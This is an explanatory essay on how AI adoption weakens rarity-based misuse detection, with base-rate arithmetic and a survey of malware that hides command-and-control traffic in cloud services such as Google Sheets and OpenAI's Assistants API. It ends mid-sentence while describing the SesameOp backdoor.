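# Why anomaly signals of AI misuse weaken as legitimate AI use spreads

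## How rarity becomes evidence, and how adoption removes it

Misuse detection means watching computers, networks and accounts for signs that somebody is using them to do harm. Defenders seldom see the harm as it happens, but they do see traces, such as a connection to an unfamiliar server, a program that starts at three in the morning, or a message with an odd turn of phrase. Some traces point to misuse by their nature. Others, called rarity-based signals, point to it mainly because few legitimate users leave them.

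Artificial intelligence has produced many of these signals. When chatbots and the language models behind them were new, a security team had reason to look more closely at an office server that contacted one, an email with the polish of machine-written text, or a program that listed folders and ran commands faster than a person can type. None of this is harmful in itself. It counted as evidence because very few honest people did it, and it becomes weaker evidence as more of them adopt the tools. The calculation behind this is much older than AI and applies equally to face masks and pagers.

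*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) defines the two main strategies in computer security for turning traces into alarms. In signature detection, the defender writes patterns in advance that describe unwanted behaviour. In anomaly detection, the defender treats as suspect whatever is unusual for a given user or computer, compared with a baseline, the record of normal behaviour. Signatures catch known attacks quickly but miss new ones. Anomaly detection can catch a new attack, or an employee who abuses legitimate access, but a patient attacker can train the system to treat his activity as normal. The idea of looking for abnormal behaviour goes back at least to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson, which *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) quotes. Anderson proposed to find intruders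 who used stolen identities by looking for work at strange hours and for abnormal frequency, volume or patterns of access.

Some signatures depend on rarity, as anomaly detectors do. A signature that matches the code of a known virus does not, because honest people have no reason to run the virus however their habits change. But a signature that fires whenever an office computer contacts an AI model's API (the interface through which other programs send it requests) assumes that office computers don't normally do this. In effect, it is an anomaly detector with a baseline fixed at the time the rule was written.

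Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, distinguished three assumptions that researchers had tended to treat as one since Dorothy Denning's founding paper of 1987: that attacks look different from normal activity, that attacks are rare, and that abnormal activity is malicious. The spread of a new technology weakens two of them at different times. Early honest adopters look abnormal but mean no harm, so abnormality becomes a poor guide to malice. Later, an attacker who uses the technology looks like everybody else, so attacks stop standing out, even though they may be as rare as before.

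### A mask in a shop

Suppose a convenience store treats a masked customer as an alarm. It has 20,000 visits in a year, and two of them are robberies. The base rate, the share of all cases that are misuse (here, robbery), is 1 in 10,000. Both robbers wear masks, so the true positive rate, the share of misuse cases that set off the alarm, is 100%. Two honest customers also wear masks, so the false positive rate, the share of legitimate cases that set off the alarm, is 2 in 19,998, or about 0.01%.

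A clerk who calls the police about every masked customer will call four times and be right twice. The alarm's precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 50%. The likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Here it is 9,999, which means a robber is 9,999 times as likely as an honest customer to walk in masked. If the ratio were 1, a mask would not be evidence either way.

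The adoption rate is the share of legitimate users who show the feature that the signal looks for. In the shop, it is the share of honest customers who wear masks, which is also the signal's false positive rate. In the spring of 2020, that share went from almost none to almost all within weeks. *Coronavirus Masks a Boon for Crooks Who Hide Their Faces* (Associated Press, 2020) quotes Tiffany Becker, who managed a store in a Pennsylvania town where masked gunmen had robbed several shops: "Before I would have called the police because having a mask wasn't normal." Lisa MacNamara, an FBI agent, said that surgical masks found during a search used to be highly suggestive, but "now everybody has masks or latex gloves." The report is a collection of anecdotes and acknowledges that nobody could estimate how many criminals were taking advantage. That number hardly matters here, because robbers had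 worn masks all along and the change was in what honest customers wore.

### Bayes' rule and the low base rate

Bayes' rule, a theorem about reversing conditional probabilities, connects these quantities:

precision = (base rate × true positive rate) ÷ [(base rate × true positive rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

The same rule is easier to use when written as odds. The odds of misuse after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the shop, the odds of robbery start at 1 to 9,999. The mask multiplies them by 9,999, giving even odds, or the clerk's 50%.

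People often confuse how common a signal is among offenders with how strongly it indicates an offence, as they did with pagers. Smith (2023), in *Bad News Beepers*, recounts a 1988 Washington Post story in which federal narcotics agents estimated that 90% of drug dealers used pagers. That figure is a true positive rate. William Beavers, the alderman behind Chicago's ban on pagers in schools, made the reverse claim that "If kids have beepers, it means they are dealing drugs." His claim is about precision, the share of pager carriers who deal drugs, and the 90% figure does not support it because precision also depends on how many other people carry pagers. That number was growing. The Post story reported that sales had risen 25% in a year, and by the 1990s about half of new subscribers wanted a pager mainly for personal use. Officials still acted on the inference. Philadelphia's school board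 voted 8 to 0 in August 1988 to ban pagers as tools of the drug trade, the Los Angeles Times reported. Pessimists Archive, in *The Forgotten War on Beepers*, cites a police lieutenant's count of 1,000 pager arrests in Chicago schools in a single school year. It also notes that New Jersey's ban for minors was still law three decades later, even though its own sponsor had tried to repeal it.

Axelsson applies the same reasoning to computers. He begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the people who have the disease. He then imagines a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, which produces 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day.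 There are two intrusions a day, and each affects ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

At this installation, a detector that misses nothing and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. Counting the records in groups of ten, as Axelsson does, gives 100,000 events a day, and the security officer would see about two real alarms and one false one. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would see the same two real alarms and about a hundred false ones, so precision would fall to about 2%. The true positive rate has much less influence. With the false positive rate at 1 in 100,000, cutting the true positive rate from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is the ability to suppress false alarms. He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions,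 and he had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Later measurements support Axelsson's argument. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied more than 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre of an American supercomputing facility, covering 2018 to 2022. Analysts there faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of the alerts were linked to a successful attack. However, at least 27% of the alerts from the later years came from real attacks that failed. Counting those as misuse makes the precision much higher, but it doesn't help an analyst find the successful break-in. The data come from one research network that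 was unusually open to outsiders, so the exact figures will not carry over to a bank, but the general pattern seems to. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey, still lists Axelsson's constraint among the main causes of alert fatigue, in which analysts become numb to alarms because there are too many.

Low precision is not inevitable, however. In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts from an AI-based detector and judged 80.1% of them correct. The detector did better on later stages of an attack, where it had more corroborating evidence, than on the initial break-in, where precision was 72.9%. These figures come from a test of Microsoft's own product, cover only the alerts that customers graded, and don't show how many attacks the detector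 missed. Even so, they suggest that alerts can be reliable when attacks are rare. Many of the remaining errors came from administrators doing legitimate work that resembled an attack.

### When honest users set off the alarm

Axelsson takes the false positive rate as given and shows that, because misuse is so rare, most alarms from even a good detector are false. AI signals, by contrast, weaken because the false positive rate itself rises year after year, while the detector and the attackers stay the same. The two problems often occur together, but they involve different terms of Bayes' rule and need different remedies. A better detector can overcome a low base rate, but it cannot help when the current one already recognises its target perfectly and honest people have started doing the same thing.

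In an earlier version of the paper, Axelsson warned that designers must avoid any rule with even a remote chance of firing on benign activity, including activity that nobody knew of when they wrote the rule and changes over time. He had seen commercial products with improvised signatures that new and quite likely traffic would set off.

Security staff call such alarms "benign triggers", meaning true alarms with a legitimate explanation. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners, then studied the views of 21 in more depth, and found that most supposed false positives were benign triggers. Yang and colleagues put the share of benign triggers in their data at 49% or more, including alarms from vulnerability scans that the centre itself had ordered and from old systems that nobody could replace. An alarm for AI use that fires when an accountant uses a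 chatbot is also a benign trigger, because it correctly detects AI use but it would be wrong to infer misuse from it.

If a signal fires on any AI use, its false positive rate equals the adoption rate, measured as the share of legitimately used devices that show AI use within the period the alarm covers. A daily alarm therefore weakens more slowly than a monthly one as adoption grows, because fewer of these devices show AI use in a day than in a month.

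Suppose a company has 100,000 devices, of which 10 are compromised. Eight of the ten show the signal because the intruder's software calls an AI model. The true positive rate stays at 80%, and only the adoption rate among the 99,990 uncompromised devices changes.

| Adoption rate | Honest devices that set off the alarm | Likelihood ratio | Precision | Alarms for each compromised device found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
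| 0.1% | 100 | 800 | 7.4% | 13.5 |
| 10% | 9,999 | 8 | 0.08% | 1,251 |
| 60% | 59,994 | 1.33 | 0.013% | 7,500 |
| 80% | 79,992 | 1 | 0.010% | 10,000 |
| 90% | 89,991 | 0.89 | 0.009% | 11,250 |

At 0.1% adoption, more than nine in ten alarms are false, but the alarm is still well worth having because an analyst who checks 108 devices finds eight of the ten intrusions. At 10% adoption, finding the same eight means checking 10,007 devices. Most of the loss in precision happens while only a minority use AI. Going from 0.1% to 10% adoption cuts precision by a factor of more than 90, and going from 10% to 60% cuts it by only a further factor of six. Each doubling of adoption halves the likelihood ratio, from any starting level. A team that reviews the rule only once "everyone uses AI" will have spent years checking a nearly worthless alarm.

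Higher AI use among attackers would not strengthen the signal much either. The true positive rate cannot exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the adoption rate among legitimate users. At 60% adoption, the maximum is 1.67, even if every intruder uses a model.

At 80% adoption, the two rates are equal. The likelihood ratio is 1, precision equals the base rate, and choosing devices by the alarm works no better than choosing them at random. Above 80%, AI use becomes weak evidence that a device is not compromised. At 90%, the absence of AI use is rare. A device that shows AI use is slightly less likely than average to be compromised, while two of the 10,001 devices without it are compromised, which is twice the base rate. Something similar happened in the Connecticut robberies that MacNamara investigated. The Associated Press reported that the suspect's alleged accomplice,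 who had gone into the stores as a lookout, made the case easier to solve because he had not worn a mask. The reversal has little practical use, however, because doubling a base rate of 1 in 10,000 does not justify an investigation, and an intruder can avoid standing out by opening a chatbot.

Formal theory supports the same conclusion without relying on particular numbers. In *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse*, Helman and Liepins (1993) modelled computer activity as the output of two random processes, one legitimate and one misuse. They proved that the difference between the two distributions limits the accuracy of any misuse detector, and added that real detectors can fall far below this limit. As legitimate users adopt AI, their distribution moves closer to the misuse distribution on the feature being monitored. When the two distributions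 are identical on that feature, no algorithm that uses it alone can tell them apart. The model also assumes that both processes are stationary, meaning that their statistics stay constant over time, and the spread of a technology clearly violates that assumption.

A detector that keeps relearning its baseline also gets worse, but less noticeably. Gates and Taylor criticised researchers for treating network traffic as static and neglecting to retrain their systems. Retraining does stop the flood of false alarms that a fixed rule produces, because AI use becomes part of the baseline. But the detector then no longer flags an intruder's AI use any more than an accountant's. These missed detections may be more dangerous than the false alarms, because nobody complains about them.

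The decline can be abrupt when a system flags anyone who reaches a set number of coincidences. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that monitors 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person matches with a probability of 0.5%, and flags anyone who matches 15 or more. An innocent person matches five on average, and in a city of a million innocent people the system flags about 226. If the chance of each match doubles to 1%, the average rises to ten and Pollanen's formula gives roughly 83,000 flags. Pollanen derives "finite system lifetimes" from this, since a system whose volume of monitored data grows exponentially fails at about the time when the expected number of chance matches reaches the threshold. In the paper, the number of attributes grows, but the formula depends only on the product of that number and the match probability.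 The same failure therefore occurs if the number of attributes stays fixed and innocent people come to match more of them.

### If misuse grows as well

Abusers also adopt AI, though. If attacks that use AI multiply, there are more to find, and the alarm may remain as useful as before.

The objection is right that precision depends only on the ratio of abusers to honest users among those who set off the alarm, so it falls only if honest use grows faster than abuse. In the example, 10 compromised devices gave a precision of 7.4% at 0.1% adoption. For precision to stay at that level, about 1,000 devices, or one in every hundred, would have to be compromised at 10% adoption, and about 5,650 at 60%. Axelsson considered the same possibility and wrote that the installation "would no doubt have a serious problem" by the time intrusions were common enough to make his alarms useful, at around 30%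 of activity.

Holding precision in this way doesn't make the signal more informative either. With 1,000 compromised devices and 10% adoption, the likelihood ratio is still 8. Alarms are correct more often because intrusions are more common, and a random inspection would also find a compromised device a hundred times as often as before. A manager who sees steady precision may conclude that the rule still works as well as it did, when the company is actually under heavier attack.

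Abuse is sometimes more common than legitimate use. Gates and Taylor cite a study of an arbitrarily chosen day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, on which 138 outside machines scanned the laboratory's network and made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of incoming connections that succeeded. If scanning counts as an attack, attacks on that network were the norm. Gates and Taylor even wondered whether defenders should use anomaly detection to pick out the legitimate traffic and then examine the rest. The balance looks very different for AI use in offices, schools and homes. More than a billion people use AI, so misuse would have to be extraordinarily widespread to match legitimate use.

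A signal too weak to support an accusation can still be useful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* examines how long a defender should wait before acting on a signal, given that acting on every alarm is costly when hackers are few and ignoring alarms makes the system pointless. In simulations, a simple waiting rule did better than several commonly used policies, including acting after a fixed number of strikes. Combinations of alerts can also be rarer than any single alert. Yang and colleagues scored each machine by how unusual its combination of alerts was on a given day, and all three of the successful attacks they could check this way stood out. Three cases are few, but they suggest that unusual combinations may remain informative after the individual alerts become common.

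### Exemptions, imitation and hiding places

Adoption is the main reason a rarity-based signal weakens, and it triggers other causes of weakening. Defenders respond to a noisy rule by adding exclusions because they have few alternatives. They usually lack the authority to remove the legitimate program that causes the noise, a more precise rule is hard and sometimes impossible to write, and deleting the rule gives up all its coverage. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced these exclusions over nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions are still in force three years after they are added.

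A typical case is a rule for detecting the deletion of important scheduled tasks on Windows computers. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus program also delete and recreate such tasks, so in 2022 a maintainer exempted every action by a machine account. The fix was sensible, but neither the rule nor the repository specifies when to review it. Someone is responsible for adding an exemption when false alarms appear, but removing it later requires knowing why it exists and whether anything now depends on it.

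Exemptions lower the false positive rate, but they also lower the true positive rate, which is harder to notice. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran judged that 64.1% of exclusions based on a file's name or location would let through an unprivileged program that used the right filename. If a company exempts its approved AI assistant by name, an intruder may be able to evade the alarm by giving their own tool the same name. The study covers a public rule collection. Companies may clean up their private copies more often, although there is no obvious reason they would have more time for this than the public maintainers do.

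AI can also change the behaviour of people who never use it. People who read a lot of machine-written prose may pick up its phrasing, and a signal based on that phrasing will then flag work they wrote without AI. In that case, estimating the false positive rate from a survey of AI use would give too low a figure.

Attackers hide in activity that is already common. Chicago's chief of detectives told the Associated Press that once masks were ordinary, a robber could leave home in one and drive for an hour without giving the police a reason to stop him. Gates and Taylor describe research in which the experimenters located a detector's blind spots and then altered an attack until it fell inside them. Attackers who use a popular service don't have to search for a blind spot, because defenders cannot block the service without stopping everyone's work. Malware authors were already hiding their traffic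 in ordinary cloud services before AI services became another option.

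## Malware that communicates through ordinary cloud services

Malware usually needs a channel, called command and control (C2), to receive orders and send back what it finds. This traffic has to cross the victim's network, and for years defenders found it by looking for connections that office computers did not normally make.

Many early botnets, which are groups of infected computers controlled by one person, took their orders over Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a text-chat system. In an office where nobody chatted over IRC, a computer that used it was worth investigating. *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* (2023), a report by Recorded Future, a company that sells information about attackers, lists the signs that defenders came to rely on: obscure or custom protocols, connections on unusual ports (numbers that separate different kinds of traffic), and addresses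 with a bad record. The first two are rarity-based signals, while a blocklist of addresses works more like the signature of a known virus.

A connection to Google Drive or Telegram shows none of these signs. It uses the same encrypted web protocol and port as a visit to a news site, and it goes to a reputable domain with the service's own valid certificate. Investigators also lose evidence, because they often trace attackers through the domains that attackers register and the certificates they make for their servers. An attacker with a free account on the service needs neither.

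Many smaller companies would miss the traffic anyway. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which estimates how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, assumes that few small and medium-sized businesses limit outgoing traffic to approved destinations. It estimates a 90% chance (range 80% to 100%) that an intruder's command and control (C2) works against such a business. These estimates rest on judgement and cover all kinds of C2.

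### From Twitter to spreadsheets

The practice goes back to at least 2007. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Yao, Fuller et al., 2023), a study of malware that abuses web services, traced it to a sample submitted in March of that year to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files. The sample downloaded and ran a program stored on Tripod, a free website host.

In a better-known case from August 2009, Jose Nazario of Arbor Networks, a network security company, discovered that somebody was using a Twitter account to control infected computers while he was investigating attacks that had knocked Twitter offline. *Hacker used Twitter to control infected PCs* (Robertson, 2009) reported that the account controlled a couple of hundred computers, mostly in Brazil. Peters (2009) called it the first known botnet to take commands from a microblog. According to ITPro's *Twitter used as command centre to control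 botnet*, the infected computers followed links in the account's status messages to collect new commands or programs. Nazario told reporters that such communication "appears as legitimate traffic to a legitimate Web site" and could get past a company's defences. Another expert warned in a Datamation article that Twitter became a more desirable target as its audience grew.

Toolmakers took up the idea quickly. By May 2010, a program could build such a botnet for anyone who could type in a Twitter username, according to eWeek's *Twitter Botnet Do-It-Yourself Tool Surfaces*. Use seems to have grown more slowly. That July, Prince (2010) still called the tactic "quite rare" in *How Attackers Use Social Networks for Command and Control Operations*. A spokesperson for the security company RSA said in the same article that the tactic appealed to criminals because they could "get lost in the crowd"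 among millions of users.

Workplace security policies made it easy for malware to blend in with legitimate traffic. *Technical Aspects of Cyber Kill Chain* (2016), a survey of attack methods, observed that most organisations' policies treated social networks as benign. Anomali's *The Rise of Malware Using Legitimate Services for Communications* (2018) noted that new services appeared so steadily that attackers had an essentially unlimited supply. That supply now includes AI services.

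Recent cases involve everyday office tools. In May 2025, Google described malware called TOUGHPROGRESS, which the China-linked group APT41 controlled through Google Calendar. According to SOC Prime, the infected computer read commands from calendar events and wrote the results into new ones. To anyone watching the network, this would have looked much like ordinary calendar use. Google wrote in its report that many attackers misuse cloud services to "blend in with legitimate activity", as quoted in Security Affairs' *China-linked APT41 used Google Calendar as C2 to control its TOUGHPROGRESS malware*.

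GRIDTIDE, malware used in a campaign that Google and its partners disrupted in February 2026, checked a Google spreadsheet for orders. When none came for a while, it checked only every five to ten minutes, probably to avoid notice. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) attributes the campaign to UNC2814, a group with suspected links to China that had broken into telecommunications companies and government bodies. Google confirmed 53 victims in 42 countries and suspected infections in at least 20 more countries.

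The alert that started the investigation came from a customer's server and was unrelated to this traffic. A program in a temporary folder had opened a command shell with full administrator rights and then checked which account it was running under. Few legitimate programs do that, regardless of which website they contact.

Other groups also used Google spreadsheets in 2026. Securonix's *Analyzing SHEET#CREEP* covers one espionage campaign, and ThaiCERT's *PATCHCORD Backdoor Found Using Google Sheets as C2 in Cyber Espionage Campaign* covers another. In both, the attackers kept a separate tab for each victim.

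### Four uses of somebody else's service

Attackers abuse cloud services in several ways, some of which leave more evidence for a network monitor to find than others. Recorded Future separates four uses, which can overlap. In full C2, the attacker and the malware communicate only by reading from and writing to the service, as in the calendar and spreadsheet cases. In dead drop resolving, the malware visits a public page only to look up the address of the attacker's real server. The Vidar malware, for example, found its servers' addresses in profiles on the social network Mastodon. The other two uses are delivering further malware to the victim and taking stolen data out.

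Recorded Future examined data from 2021 and 2022 on more than 400 malware families (groups of closely related programs) and found that 25% of them abused legitimate services. The table shows how those families used the services and what traces each use leaves on the victim's network.

| Use | Share of the abusing families | Traces left on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Full C2 | 29% | Repeated connections to the service only |
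| Looking up a server's address | 24% | A visit to the service, then a connection to the attacker's server |
| Delivering malware | 27% | A download from the service; later C2 may go elsewhere |
| Taking data out | 47% | An upload to the service |

Only full C2 removes the attacker's own server from the victim's traffic entirely. After an address lookup, the malware still has to connect to an attacker's server, and the older signs apply to that connection. About 7% of all the families used full C2 over a legitimate service (29% of the 25% that abused such services).

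Malware that steals passwords and other data was the most likely to abuse a service, at 37% of families. The figure was 17% for mobile malware, 15% for backdoors and other remote-access programs, and 14% for programs that install other malware. The company warned that its data leaned towards threats it already knew how to detect. It also left out ransomware and programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency, because they rarely have their own C2 servers.

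### Has the practice grown?

Recorded Future cautions against comparing its 25% with an earlier figure it cites from 2016 research, in which Anomali found that 9% of the malware it examined could use legitimate services for C2. Anomali counted samples, or individual files, while Recorded Future counted malware families.

Shares counted by family and by sample can differ widely, because one family may produce thousands of samples and another only three. If a quarter of all families abused cloud services but produced relatively few files, the share would be 25% by family and might be 9% by sample in the same year. The two reports' figures also measure different behaviour, since Anomali's covers C2 while Recorded Future's 25% includes malware that only uploads stolen data or downloads a file. Counting only full C2 lowers Recorded Future's figure to about 7%, and adding every family that looks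 up addresses raises it to at most 13%. The gap between the reports therefore cannot establish a trend in either direction.

Yao and colleagues provide a better comparison because they used the same method for every year. They drew 1,000 random Windows malware samples from VirusTotal for each year from 2020 to 2022 and analysed how each communicated. The share that relied entirely on legitimate web services rose from 5.3% in 2020 to 14.1% in 2021 and 17.3% in 2022. The first increase is far too large to be chance, but the second is close to the smallest that samples of this size can detect.

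This is good evidence of growth over three years, with some reservations. VirusTotal receives whatever people choose to upload, so one prolific malware family can shift the figures. The researchers also counted a wide range of services, including sites that tell a computer its own internet address. Their study is better known for finding 893 abusive samples in 10,000, but that figure is a poor guide to prevalence because they had enlarged the collection with 7,000 samples that Netskope, a cloud security company, already suspected of abusing web services. Even among those suspected samples, 32% had contacted a popular site only to check that the internet connection worked.

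A larger study by the same group has a similar limitation. Fuller, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Web Application Security Through Proactive Dead Drop Resolver Remediation*, analysed 100,000 malware samples from 2012 to 2022 and found that 8,906 looked up server addresses on popular services. The study included only malware that contacted at least one web service, so the 8.9% rate applies only to such malware. A few families can also account for much of a sample count. Of the 8,906 samples, 6,053 used Pastebin, a site for sharing text, and all of those came from 32 families.

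More recent reports don't give a comparable share. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) describes Russian state groups as relying increasingly on legitimate services. In its *2025 Year in Review*, the company expects attackers to keep using these services, but acknowledges that its year-on-year comparisons are imperfect.

Attackers still use their own servers. In Yao and colleagues' 2022 sample, 813 of the 1,000 programs communicated only with servers that attackers controlled. Recorded Future counted twice as many active C2 servers in 2024 as in 2023, partly because its detection methods had improved. A company that stopped looking for unusual destinations would therefore miss most malware.

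### Cover, cost and resistance to takedown

The usual explanation is that attackers want to blend in. According to the *Web Service* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, computers on the victim's network probably already connect to these sites before the break-in. Recorded Future adds that attackers moved to popular services partly because defenders had become better at spotting unusual traffic. If so, the success of anomaly detection helped push attackers to services where it could not work.

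With a free account on a cloud service, the attacker also doesn't have to rent a server, register a domain or set up encryption. Signing up involves little vetting, and the service rarely goes down. If the attacker does run a server and the authorities seize it, a dead drop on the cloud service can direct the malware to a new one.

The pattern of abuse suggests that these practical advantages matter a good deal. In Recorded Future's data, programs that steal data abuse services more than twice as often as backdoors do, even though backdoors have more need of cover because they have to stay hidden for months. Data stealers have little further need of the computer once they have taken its data, and criminals sell many of them to buyers with little technical skill, who value easy setup. Of the programs that abuse services, 38% of the backdoors but only 9% of the data stealers use them for full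 C2, where a long-lived connection has to escape notice.

The services that malware abuses most are not always the ones where its traffic would blend in best. Pastebin was the most abused cloud storage service, slightly ahead of Google Drive, although far more offices have a reason to use Google Drive. Among social media, YouTube and Steam Community, a site for people who play video games, were joint leaders, although Steam traffic would stand out in an accounts department. Recorded Future suggests that Steam was attractive for another reason. Valve, which owns the site, had declined to act against profiles that Vidar was using because it considered letting users share information more important.

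Takedowns have also led some attackers to change services. The Russian group BlueDelta switched to Ngrok, a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, after defenders tried to take down its infrastructure. More recently, Netskope described eight unrelated malware families that look up server addresses on blockchains, whose records nobody can delete. Malware used to keep such addresses on Telegram and text-sharing sites. Blockchain traffic is surely rarer than Telegram traffic in most offices, so these attackers appear to have accepted being somewhat easier to notice in exchange for address records that can't be taken down.

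Cover therefore probably matters most to espionage groups, while convenience probably explains much of the ordinary crime. None of these studies compares how often malware uses each service with how often offices do, which would test this more directly. The motive doesn't change the likelihood ratio of a given connection, but it does affect which services attackers use next. Attackers who want cover will follow legitimate users to whatever service becomes popular, while those who want a free and durable account will also use services that a particular company hardly uses, where defenders still have a chance of noticing them.

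### Rarity inside one company

The precision of an alarm on a cloud service's traffic depends on how many people use the service locally, and a service with hundreds of millions of users can still be rare in a particular office. Suppose two companies have 10,000 computers each, and each has five computers infected with malware that receives commands through Notion, a note-sharing tool. In the first company, three employees with uninfected computers also use Notion. An alarm on Notion traffic flags eight computers, five of them infected, so its precision is 62.5%. In the second company, 6,000 such employees use Notion, and the same alarm has a precision of 0.08%.

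Recorded Future therefore advises companies to start by blocking or flagging services that attackers are known to abuse and that their own staff don't need. Doing so takes little effort and requires no understanding of the malware. It also limits attackers who want to use a legitimate service to those that the company itself uses and can study.

Blocking one service is only a start, because attackers can move to another. One example is BlueBravo, Recorded Future's name for a Russian espionage group that Microsoft called Nobelium. By August 2023 it had moved its C2 from Notion to Microsoft's OneDrive, having earlier abused Trello (project boards), Firebase (a platform for app developers) and Dropbox. A company without Notion users could have blocked the earlier channel or noticed it immediately. But many of the same companies would have used OneDrive widely, because it comes with Microsoft's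 office software. A rule about Notion would not have affected the new channel, and blocking OneDrive would have disrupted people's work.

For services that staff do use, Recorded Future recommends learning the normal pattern of use and looking for departures from it. It suggests checking which department a connection comes from, whether a browser or some other program made it, and whether it used the service's API. These checks divide connections into smaller categories, some of which are still rare. For example, employees open Google spreadsheets all day, but a connection to one from a telephone company's database server would be unusual.

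Google's advice on finding GRIDTIDE uses this approach. One of its searches looks for programs other than web browsers that contact particular functions of Google Sheets. If a company's analysts move data with scripts, the search will also find those scripts. trackr.live's *GRIDTIDE's C2 Is a Google Sheet You Don't Own*, a blog post for security practitioners, therefore proposes limiting the search to servers that never use Sheets and exempting known data tools by the name they send when they connect. Malware can send the same name, so the exemption has the same weakness that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found in public detection rules. The post's stronger suggestion is to let servers connect only to approved destinations, which removes the channel and the need to monitor it.

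Unusual combinations of events also help detect this malware. Recorded Future's example is a program that contacts Telegram and then immediately connects directly to an IP address, as malware does after looking up its server. Companies can also decrypt employees' outgoing traffic at a checkpoint, which can reveal the account or document behind a connection. This creates privacy and legal problems because it also exposes what honest employees are doing.

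However, a company has to work to keep a service rare on its own network. When the marketing department adopts Notion, the company has to unblock it, and Notion traffic starts to become a weaker signal there, as it did elsewhere. The defence works best for companies that keep track of which services their staff use. Recorded Future found that most organisations had only limited controls on web access.

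### The view from inside the service

A victim of GRIDTIDE could see, at most, that one of its servers was exchanging encrypted messages with Google. Even a company that used Google's software for its own documents would have found no trace of the malware in its document logs, because the spreadsheet belonged to the attacker's account. Google could examine the account and the spreadsheet directly. It closed the attacker's cloud projects, disabled the accounts and notified victims. After the calendar case, it also developed fingerprints to find and remove other malicious calendars.

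Researchers at Securonix got a similar view by logging in to the attacker's spreadsheet with credentials contained in the malware they were studying. They found tabs for 91 active victims, including 90 they could not have found by examining any one victim's network.

Service owners can also follow an attacker from one account to the next, and across services if they work together. Yao and colleagues matched details, such as filenames, that reappeared on different platforms. In one exercise, they started with six abusive items and found eleven more to remove.

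But a provider doesn't automatically know which accounts are malicious. Fuller and colleagues point out that a service makes everyone connect in the same way, so malware's connections look like anybody else's to the provider too. The content often doesn't help either, because attackers encode the server addresses they post, sometimes in several layers, and a provider cannot try every possible decoding on every post.

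But the malware has to contain the method for decoding its messages. Fuller and colleagues extracted these methods automatically and found only seven distinct ones among the 8,906 samples. A provider that has one of these methods can search its whole platform for text that decodes to a known malicious address. Such a match would remain strong evidence no matter how popular the service became. With the providers' help, the researchers removed 94.4% of the dead drops they had identified, which disrupted at least 6,674 malware samples.

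Before it can search this way, the provider needs a sample of the malware, which usually comes from a victim or a researcher and can take a long time to arrive. For abusive content still online, Yao and colleagues found an average of 253 days between its creation and the first submission of the related malware to VirusTotal. When the researchers began contacting providers, 430 of the 893 abusive samples in their study still had live content on a service. Half of the malicious content was gone by the time they published, and Georgia Tech (2023) later reported that 79.8% was gone.

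The GRIDTIDE investigation benefited because Google owns both the spreadsheet service and Mandiant, the security company that was monitoring the customer's server. Mandiant saw the suspicious program, which was invisible from inside the spreadsheet service, and Google could then trace the attacker's accounts and infrastructure to victims around the world. In most attacks, different companies hold the evidence from the server and the evidence from the cloud service.

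## Traffic from a company's network to AI services

AI services give attackers the same cover as online spreadsheets and calendars, but they also provide a model that can write commands on request. To detect either kind of abuse, a defender has to start with what an outside observer can learn from an AI request.

When a program on an employee's computer sends a question to OpenAI, it first looks up api.openai.com in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. It then opens an encrypted connection to the server, which carries the question and the answer. A monitor on the company's network can usually record the server's name, the time, the length of the connection and the amount of data sent each way. Security software on the computer can also record which program opened the connection and where that program's file is stored.

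Encryption prevents the monitor from seeing the question, the answer, which model the program requested, the API key (the secret code that identifies the customer's account), and the part of the web address after the server's name. A request to summarise a contract and a request to fetch an intruder's next command can therefore look the same. A company that decrypts its outgoing traffic can tell them apart, but Akamai, which delivers web traffic for other companies and sells security services, describes outgoing connections to cloud APIs as "often uninspected".

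Akamai wrote that traffic to AI services is becoming normal as organisations adopt AI tools, and it found 151 distinct chat endpoints (addresses that accept chat requests) in its customers' data. That count does not measure the adoption rate. A company can measure its own adoption rate from DNS records by counting the computers that look up an AI service's name on an ordinary day.

### A backdoor that kept its messages at OpenAI

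In July 2025, Microsoft's incident response team investigated a break-in where the intruders had been present for several months. The team found a backdoor, which Microsoft named SesameOp and described publicly that November. It communicated through OpenAI's Assistants API, which let developers set up custom AI assistants and store conversations with them. The attackers used the API only for storage, and OpenAI's review found that their account had never used a model.

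Each assistant had a name, a description and a set of instructions, all of them ordinary text fields that the customer could fill in. The attackers used these fields as labels for their messages. On an infected computer, the backdoor went through the following steps:

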